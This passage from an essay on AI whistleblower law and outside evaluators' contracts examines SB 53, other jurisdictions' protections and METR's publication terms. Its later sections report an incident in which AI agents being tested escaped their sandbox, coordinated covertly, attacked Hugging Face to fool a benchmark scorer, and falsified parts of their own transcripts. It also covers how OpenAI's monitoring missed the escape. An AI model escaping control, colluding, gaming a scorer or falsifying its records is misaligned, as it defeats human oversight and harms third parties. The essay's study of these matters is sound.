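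The judgement that BRE's 2001 result should have been public rests on what the test showed and who needed to know it, so these gaps do not weaken it. They do limit what anyone can conclude about how often insiders are right, or how often a correction does more good than harm. Finding out would require counting the disputes that ended quietly. An AI evaluator could begin by keeping a dated list of every public claim that its staff thought misstated their results, including those that nobody corrected and those the staff later changed their minds about.

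## What employment and whistleblower law protects

If the red-teamer works in San Francisco, her company can probably dismiss her for telling a reporter that 14 of her 200 attempts succeeded, but it cannot legally punish her for giving the same figure to California's Attorney General if she had good reason to believe that the chief executive's claim broke the law. Most American whistleblower law likewise protects what employees tell officials or their own managers. The European Union and Britain also protect some disclosures to the public.

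### At-will employment and the duty of confidence

Every American state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, which means that either side can end it at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech rarely helps a researcher at a private company, because it restrains the government rather than private employers. The company could therefore dismiss her for embarrassing the chief executive with a public correction, even if she only quoted the published system card and so could not be sued for breach of confidence.

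Revealing an unpublished figure is riskier. The researcher has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and an employee owes her employer some duty of confidence even without one. The company could ask a court to order her to stop and to pay damages. It might also argue that the result was a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it.

California courts make an exception to at-will employment when a dismissal violates a public policy written into law. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts at Ralee Engineering and complained to his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. After the company dismissed him, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that he could sue, because federal aircraft safety rules expressed such a policy. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*,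 argues that this exception gives AI employees significant rights without the demanding conditions of SB 53. But Green had complained only inside the company, so his case offers little support to an employee who has spoken to a newspaper.

### What a California employee may report

Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a company may not retaliate against an employee for reporting information that she reasonably believes shows a breach of federal or state law. She may report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting such things is part of her job.

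SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so employees can now report such claims as breaches of law under this older rule. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the first time employees have been able to correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks, though only to authorities.

The red-teamer could therefore report the "found no way" statement under SB 53 in the nerve-agent version of the case, but in the lock-picking version she would need another law. The most likely one is California's ban on false advertising, which covers untrue claims a company makes to sell a product and should have known were untrue. A court might decide that an interview is not advertising, but she would still be protected if she had reasonably believed it was.

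The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects some employees when nobody has broken a law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A red-teamer who tests whether a model helps people build weapons almost certainly qualifies. She could tell the Attorney General that the model helps users make nerve agents in 7% of attempts, even if the chief executive had never mentioned the tests.

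That kind of report has to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a danger that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents might not either. An employee who is unsure whether a danger meets the threshold is safer reporting a breach of law, if she can find one.

Covered employees may take their reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. In the invented case, the chief executive would be left out, removing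 one of the main obstacles to an internal correction. Anonymity is harder to provide because he could guess which six people knew about the 14 successes, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid him from trying to identify the person who reported.

### What happens after a report

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can make the company pay her legal fees and can suspend the punishment while the case continues, even if the company appeals.

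This burden of proof could matter to someone who makes a report to the Attorney General and speaks to the press on the same day. The company could lawfully fire her for the press statement, but it would have to convince a court that it was not also reacting to the report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Luskin also complains that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages. However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* warns employers that covered employees can sue for damages. The risk of a long lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does.

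A report to the Attorney General may never reach the people who heard the interview. The state's whistleblower hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during its first review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, with identifying details removed. The public would learn about "found no way" only if the Attorney General spoke publicly or went to court. He can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from a large frontier developer. SB 53 also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for them.

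Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 expressly protects a disclosure to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

### Contractors and evaluators

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments in the first week of September 2025 cut the list to employees in safety roles. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch complain that lawmakers also dropped protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. As a result, a confidentiality agreement can bar an evaluator from taking a concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public.

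An individual red-teamer hired as a contractor may count as an employee under California law, and so have more protection than a contractor would. For most purposes, the state presumes that a person who works for pay is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI company's usual business, so Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to review their contracts with outside workers. Still, a contractor can't count on winning that argument.

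Section 1102.5 probably stops an evaluator organisation from dismissing an employee who reports a developer to the state, but it does not stop the developer from refusing to work with that organisation again.

### Which companies count as frontier developers

SB 53 applies only to frontier developers. The threshold for being one is 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. As of January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

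Anthropic's status as a large frontier developer is less clear than its reputation suggests. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and one model above that threshold is enough to qualify. A commenter on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded it. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, Anthropic qualifies.

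Kaplan's disclosure matters even if Anthropic is covered, because two parts of SB 53 use the threshold differently. The ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models, each trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The protection for covered employees extends to dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes. A safety tester could therefore be protected for reporting that a model below the threshold was catastrophically dangerous, even though a false public claim about the same model might not breach SB 53.

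Laboratories usually keep these figures secret, so an employee may not know whether her model exceeds the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, one-tenth as high, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most companies. As Pho noted, the state gave another reason for excluding the attack, that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents.

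### The argument over SB 53

Critics say lawmakers left out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with American laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Before anyone is hurt, covered employees may report a catastrophic danger and any employee may report a breach of law, so the Public Press goes too far in reporting that employees have no protection until harm occurs.

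Defenders reply that a broader law would have invited abuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that more people would use the protections unfairly if too many had access to them, and that the laboratories had a real interest in their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is a stronger argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting reports to the Attorney General, whose office can keep the information confidential. It is also no reason to exclude evaluators, who already handle confidential material.

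*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls SB 53 a "critical first step" towards a system in which companies disclose their practices and government checks them. But the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If so, it was a mistake to narrow the group of people who could safely report to him. Ganz and Koch add that the state needs people who can understand the reports it receives. In a survey of frontier laboratory staff by Koch's organisation, no respondent was confident that government would understand and act on their concerns.

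A ban on false statements may also encourage companies to say nothing. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that silence about catastrophic risk would be safer for a company than any statement a prosecutor might call misleading. SB 53 limits this silence by requiring large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, but it does not require chief executives to discuss them in interviews.

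### New York and Congress

New York, California and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsors relied on an existing state law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 is broader than California's law because it protects individual contractors who work for the business and covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

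Section 740 protects a New York red-teamer who reports to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislature or one of its members. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The section does not protect disclosures to the press. She would have a good case for protection if she reported the nerve-agent result. It would be harder to argue that the lock-picking result endangered public safety, so for that she would do better to rely on the state's law against deceptive business practices.

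No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith, and reports would not have to involve a minimum level of deaths or damage. The bill appears not to have passed, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if enacted, it would protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the public.

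### Federal rules on secrets and working conditions

Some older federal rules can still override a confidentiality agreement. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule covers private as well as listed companies, and it protects other people as well as employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC.

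This makes it one of the few American rules that an outside evaluator can use. But a false safety claim breaks securities law only if it misleads investors. If the chief executive gave his interview while the company was raising money, the red-teamer or an evaluator could plausibly report it. The strongest federal remedies for retaliation against people who report securities fraud are available only to those who reported to the SEC before their employers punished them, as the Supreme Court held in 2018. An employee who complained only to her manager would have to rely on other protections.

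The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an individual, including a contractor, immunity if she reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a newspaper. As worded, it protects her only from trade-secret claims, so the company might still sue her for breach of contract.

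Federal labour law comes closer to protecting public speech. Under section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, employees may act together to improve their working conditions, which can include talking to journalists. The Act does not protect supervisors or contractors, and it does not protect complaints about a product unless they are connected to the employees' own conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over terms of employment.

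More than sixty years later, a group of satellite television installers did better. They told a local news station that their employer was docking their pay and had told them to lie to customers about why a telephone connection was needed. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016 that the company had broken the law by firing them. Six red-teamers who protested together that the company made them put their names to false claims would have a similar argument, but a single red-teamer who only wanted the public to know the true success rate would not.

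### Government scientists

The constitutional right to free speech does protect government employees, but the Supreme Court limited that protection in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his superiors saying that a police affidavit contained serious misrepresentations, and he claimed that they punished him for it. The Court ruled 5–4 that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the Constitution does not protect them from being disciplined by their employer for what they say.

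A government tester who objects to the word "certified" would therefore have no constitutional protection for a memo to her director if writing such memos was her job. Oddly, she might have some for a letter to a newspaper, because she would be writing as a citizen, although a court would weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running itself.

American federal employees also have the Whistleblower Protection Act, which, unusually, protects some disclosures to anyone, including reporters. The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure reveals a breach of law, an abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger to public safety, or another wrong listed in the Act. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a journalist in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim protection even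 though an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure, because only a statute or a secrecy order from the president could remove that protection.

Congress extended the Act in 2012 to cover attempts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research or technical information, if the employee reasonably believes the distortion causes one of the listed wrongs. When a minister or agency head misdescribes a tester's results, this provision fits better than almost any other American law. The word "certified" would not qualify if it was merely loose wording, but it might if she reasonably believed that hospitals were about to use an unsafe model because of it. She could then say publicly that her centre had certified nothing, but she could not add the developer's confidential data, because another federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority.

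### Laws that can protect going public

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, self-employed people, contractors and contractors' staff who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 15, a person who makes a public disclosure is protected in any of these situations:

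- She reported to an outside authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not work, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

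To be protected, a researcher must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If she must reveal a secret to expose a breach, her employer generally cannot hold her liable for doing so, and she cannot sign these rights away.

Three months is too long to wait to correct an interview that almost all of its audience will have heard within a few weeks. A researcher who wanted to correct a false statement quickly would have to show an imminent danger or a good reason to distrust the authority. She would also have to identify a breach of EU law. The AI Act contains no general ban on misleading the public about test results, but she might argue that the company had failed to manage a serious risk, or that it had misled consumers, which EU consumer law forbids.

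The Directive helps evaluators much more than SB 53 does. It forbids companies to retaliate by cancelling a contract for services, and it also protects organisations that a whistleblower works for. An evaluator in Paris could rely on both protections. The EU's AI Office also opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025, and Ganz and Koch suggested that American insiders might use it if they had no expert authority at home. They could report to it, but European law would not normally stop a company in San Francisco from dismissing them.

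Britain protects public disclosures under the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several listed failures. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, and the concealment of any of these. Section 43G then sets further conditions for telling the press or the public:

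1. She reasonably believes that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true.
2. She is not acting for personal gain.
3. She has already told her employer or an official regulator much the same thing, or reasonably expects her employer to punish her for doing so. If no regulator covers the subject, a reasonable fear that the employer will conceal or destroy evidence is enough.
4. Going public is reasonable in all the circumstances.

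When a tribunal decides whether a researcher's disclosure was reasonable, it considers whom she told, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing, how the employer responded to any earlier report, and whether she followed its procedures. It also considers whether she broke a duty of confidence that her employer owed to someone else. This could count against an evaluator's employee, because the evaluator has promised to keep a developer's secrets.

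Section 43H covers failures of an "exceptionally serious nature". The worker must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not act for personal gain, but she does not have to tell anyone else first.

A red-teamer in London whose managers refused to correct the false claim "found no way" could satisfy section 43G if the claim endangered somebody. Disclosing the nerve-agent result might also satisfy section 43H, although a tribunal would ask why she had told a newspaper and not the police or a regulator. Any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void. The law also covers testers at the UK's AI Security Institute. But a worker loses protection if the disclosure is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act criminalises some disclosures by civil servants.

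### What California accuses OpenAI of saying

In a November 2026 suit, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave false assurances about safety when it told the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". The state says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

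No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which mainly concern how OpenAI supervised its tests, not whether an executive misreported a result. But they show how a false safety claim can be challenged in court without SB 53. The state sued partly under its unfair-competition law, which forbids deceptive business practices and sets no minimum number of deaths. Section 1102.5 would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the monitoring fail and reported the company's assurances to the Attorney General as a breach of that law.

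### Whether a moral duty can outrun the law

The table shows how far the law protects each response, assuming the researcher reasonably believes what she says. A "listed wrong" is a kind of wrongdoing or danger that the relevant law covers.

| Response | California employee | New York employee or individual contractor | US federal scientist | EU worker or contractor | British worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
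| Internal correction | Protected for a breach of law; safety staff also for catastrophic danger | Protected for a breach of law or public danger | Protected for a listed wrong | Protected for a breach of EU law in a covered field | Protected for a listed wrong |
| Report to a regulator | Protected on the same grounds | Protected, usually after telling the employer | Protected for a listed wrong | Protected, with no need to report internally first | Protected if the regulator covers the subject |
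| Withdrawal of association | No specific protection | No specific protection | No specific protection | Only if it meets Article 15 | Only if it meets section 43G or 43H |
| Public correction | Not expressly protected | Not protected by section 740 | Protected for a listed wrong, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it | Protected if it meets Article 15 | Protected if it meets section 43G or 43H |

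These laws protect withdrawal of association poorly because legislators designed them for people who disclose information, and someone who withdraws her name tries to disclose as little as possible. A London researcher who said only "please stop citing our report" might have revealed too little to count as a whistleblower.

None of these laws creates the moral duty. A researcher who owes the public the truth still owes it after moving from London to San Francisco. Roger Boisjoly's reasons for telling the *Challenger* commission what he knew did not depend on whether a statute protected his job. If a duty required legal protection, nobody would have had a duty to expose a dangerous product before whistleblower laws existed, which is hard to believe.

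The law changes how much a researcher risks by speaking, and most accounts of the duty to speak take that risk into account. J. O. Urmson's argument against demanding heroism would excuse an unprotected red-teamer who kept quiet in public. It gives her much less excuse for failing to report to the Attorney General, since the company may not punish her for that and no contract can forbid it. She would still be taking a risk, however. If the company punished her anyway, she might win her case only after three years, and by then other employers would have read about it.

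A protected report may also fulfill only part of the researcher's duty. If she owes the truth to the hospital that is relying on the interview, telling an official who may keep it confidential is not enough. She should then look for a low-risk way to inform the hospital, such as pointing it to the published page of the system card. If no such page exists, a grave and imminent danger could still oblige her to speak without protection, just as a duty to rescue can require some risk, but a misleading public statement about lock-picking could not.

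Lawmakers who want testers to make corrections must therefore decide whom they are willing to protect. California's legislators considered protecting contractors but decided against it. Until they add that protection, any duty of public correction in the state will fall mostly on people who can withstand being dismissed, and an evaluator's junior staff seldom can.

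## What outside evaluators' contracts let them say

American law gives outside evaluators very little protection, so what they can say about a misstatement depends mostly on the contract they signed before testing began. Clinical researchers also test products for the companies that make them, and a 1996 dispute in Toronto changed which contracts many of them will sign.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

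Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. Their regular transfusions leave excess iron in the body, which can destroy the heart and liver. Olivieri was testing deferiprone, a pill that might replace the standard iron-removing drug, which had to drip under the skin for hours on most nights. The drug company Apotex helped pay for her trials. In 1993 she signed a contract for one of them that required her to keep information from the trial secret until a year after the trial ended, unless Apotex agreed to release it. She could share the information with a regulator, but only to get the drug approved.

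By early 1996 she believed that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients, whose iron would then build up again. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients. After she sent Apotex a copy of the new consent form, the company ended the Toronto trials in May and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else, but she still informed the patients.

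The following year she found what she thought was a worse danger, scarring of the liver, and she and her colleagues published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998. Among the patients whose biopsies they could compare, scarring had progressed in 5 of 14 on deferiprone and in none of 12 on the older drug. If the two drugs had been equally safe, the chance of all five cases falling in the deferiprone group would have been about 3%. This was a good reason to warn people, but with so few patients it was weak evidence that the drug caused the scarring.

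A 1998 review commissioned by the hospital criticised Olivieri for how she had reported the liver finding. Three academics who investigated for the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded in 2001 that this criticism was based on incorrect information. They found that she had acted properly and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to defend her. During the dispute, the university was negotiating a donation of about $20 million from Apotex. Ontario's medical regulator also cleared her of misconduct in 2001.

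None of this settled whether she was right about the drug. In 2002 an Apotex-funded study compared liver biopsies from 56 other patients and found no progression of scarring. Regulators approved deferiprone in Europe in 1999, in the United States in 2011 and in Canada in 2015, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed or did not suit. Some later trials suggested it removes iron from the heart better than the older drug. Olivieri has continued to report harm, including in a 2019 study of patients in Toronto.

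Olivieri's patients were entitled to know that she saw a risk, even if she later turned out to be wrong. But competent people with all the data could disagree about that risk, so Apotex's confidence in the drug was not clearly a misstatement. Olivieri was warning her patients rather than correcting a misstatement. A contract clause about corrections can be narrower than the freedom she needed, because it only has to let evaluators correct claims that the results plainly contradict.

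### What medicine changed

In September 2001, the editors of leading medical journals jointly announced that they would examine sponsors' contracts more closely. They now advise authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to a study's data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. In 2001, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals resolved to refuse contracts that let a sponsor suppress results. Under Canada's national research ethics policy, undue limits on publishing clinical trial findings are unacceptable.

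Sponsors still have some influence over what researchers publish. They can commonly read a manuscript for a month or two before submission, to remove their own secrets and apply for patents. In a 2005 survey of American medical schools, more than 85% said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it, but half of the schools would let the sponsor write the draft.

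Medical schools can insist on such terms because drug companies need their patients and doctors, and because journals can reject a paper whose authors gave up control of it. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff has neither advantage. Only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model, and the evaluator usually publishes on its own website, where no editor checks its contract.

### METR's notes on independence

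METR attached a note on independence to its reports on three OpenAI models: GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had to review and approve all three reports. In the GPT-5.6 Sol note, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look only for confidential information. It also says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. Legally, though, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that rested on confidential material. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight they can rely on.

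METR says it accepted these terms because it thinks developers should be able to show outsiders technical details without those details spreading further, and that it is reasonable for developers to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wanted to try out ways of doing evaluations before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR sent OpenAI a draft of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report on 14 November and published it five days later, a quick review by medical standards.

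METR's Lucas Sato has also said what OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some background on an interim report, and details of an "assurance checklist". The checklist covers things METR cannot test for itself, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide information. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR printed a summary of OpenAI's answers and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. If an executive repeated a false assurance from the checklist in an interview, METR would probably have no way of knowing it was false.

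Under these terms, how far METR could correct a misstatement depends on where its evidence came from. It may freely publish anything that rests only on public information. If an executive said METR had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with 270 hours of unaided work, METR could point to its own post, which explains why that reading is wrong. But METR's favourable remarks about OpenAI's monitoring drew on incidents OpenAI had described to it privately. If an executive exaggerated those remarks, METR could quote what it had already published, but it would need OpenAI's permission to reveal an incident that showed the exaggeration.

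OpenAI has apparently honoured the informal understanding so far, but the understanding doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator most needs the right to speak when it has fallen out with the developer, and by then it can rely only on the contract.

### Better terms, and what they cost

METR negotiated more freedom for the pilot behind its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. The four participating companies could not veto the report. They saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. In return, METR let any company withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR was finding and left. If one did, and its chief executive later claimed that outside experts had found nothing worrying, METR might not be free to contradict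 the claim.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented below the post that the evaluator has more need of the relationship than the company has of the evaluation.

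The June report on GPT-5.6 Sol again required OpenAI's approval, so better terms for one project do not automatically carry over to the next. The table compares these arrangements with the terms of METR's August investigation.

| Work | Developer's control over publication | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions that rested on non-public information | A note on independence |
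| *Frontier Risk Report* | No veto, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | A statement about redactions and an account of the compromises |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms | A statement about redactions and a description of the scope |

An evaluator can avoid contractual restrictions on what it publishes by testing a model that is already public. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, and the three it produced without any company's involvement were all about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. No developer could redact those reports, but METR also had no access to information about the companies' internal incidents, so it had less to say about their safeguards.

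### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail the terms on which OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

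OpenAI chose the dates the evaluators could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

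The first records OpenAI supplied, about 285 transcripts of agents at work, were far from complete. The investigators discovered this when they took a random sample of messages from the board and could trace only three of the 15 that concerned the attack to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, traced roughly a quarter, and later provided a much larger set of transcripts. By the end, the investigators estimated that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Without that check, they could have misinformed the public even if they had been free to publish everything they wanted to.

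OpenAI used its right to redact to limit the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred. It also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained the main model. The investigators made corrections and changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's more general comments.

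### A statement about what is missing

A reader of a redacted report can't usually tell whether the missing material matters. The "redaction summary statement", which METR had already used in the *Frontier Risk Report*, is meant to address this. At the top of the report, the investigators state whether the company removed anything important to their conclusions that the text does not mention. If it did, and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, the investigators would have to disclose that in the statement. In the Hugging Face report, they stated that there were no such omissions.

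An evaluator's statement that nothing important was redacted is informative only if the evaluator would have been willing to disclose an important redaction. Suppose one report in ten has one. If evaluators would disclose 80% of these, a statement that there were none lowers the chance of an important redaction from 10% to about 2%. If they would disclose only 20% for fear of losing access, the chance would still be about 8%, and readers would learn almost nothing from the statement. METR conceded that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details from the *Frontier Risk Report* that METR did not judge important enough to mention, so readers have to trust its judgement of what is important.

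The statement also covers only what the company removed from the report, not records it never supplied or questions it ruled out, so the description of the scope is just as necessary.

### What the investigators added

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The investigators had started work a week earlier, and their report on 26 August added the numbers of agents and messages and a different explanation for the break-in. The agents could already produce the answers, and seemed to have broken in to find out how the benchmark would score them so that they could fool the scorer.

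Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared Wijk and colleagues' report with the one OpenAI published the same day. She noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues wrote that those instructions required the agents to solve each task by one specified route. They also warned that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so some of the evidence was unreliable.

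The new account of the motive is one of the clearest examples of outside evaluators changing a developer's public story, but it is less clearly a correction of a misstatement. OpenAI gave its first explanation early in its own investigation, and the evaluators say only that the other motive "seemed" to be the main one. OpenAI had also invited them in and let them publish, so the episode doesn't show what evaluators can do when a developer objects.

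The outside evaluators could neither confirm nor correct what OpenAI said about monitoring, because the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards. California's lawsuit against OpenAI now largely concerns monitoring.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work by METR and Redwood as a third-party assessment that informed its own analysis. The investigators state that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. If an executive said that METR had "verified" OpenAI's report, anyone could correct the claim by quoting that statement. Publishing the scope of an evaluation is therefore an easy way to protect against misstatements, because it lets people without access to the evidence refute an exaggerated endorsement.

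### Whether the investigation was independent

LessWrong readers argued about this in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove text it didn't like and could refuse to invite the same people next time. The commenter argued that this gave OpenAI the publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. They praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted the company to give outsiders the access and editorial freedom that American plane crash investigators have.

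Others objected to the narrow scope and the small team. The investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They reported that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying.

One commenter believed the agents had made their plans before the period that most of the records covered. The commenter thought the investigators should have asked OpenAI for the earlier material and publicly recused themselves if it refused. Another added that METR had some leverage, because the investigation had already been announced and METR's departure would have embarrassed OpenAI.

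In a footnote to their report, the investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions on the seven questions. One commenter pointed out that the root causes were outside the investigation's scope. A reader also noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first records proved inadequate.

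The critics are right that nobody should treat the report as a general clearance of OpenAI, and the investigators never offered it as one. But "in any sense" goes too far, because the report includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to want published and discloses what the company controlled. Withdrawing would have been a stronger protest, but it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked. The threat to withdraw would be more useful while the two sides are still negotiating the scope than after the evaluator has learned things that only it can report.

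The terms left the investigators some freedom to comment as individuals. The same week, one of them published a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and in its subtitle called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Other evaluators and the first standards

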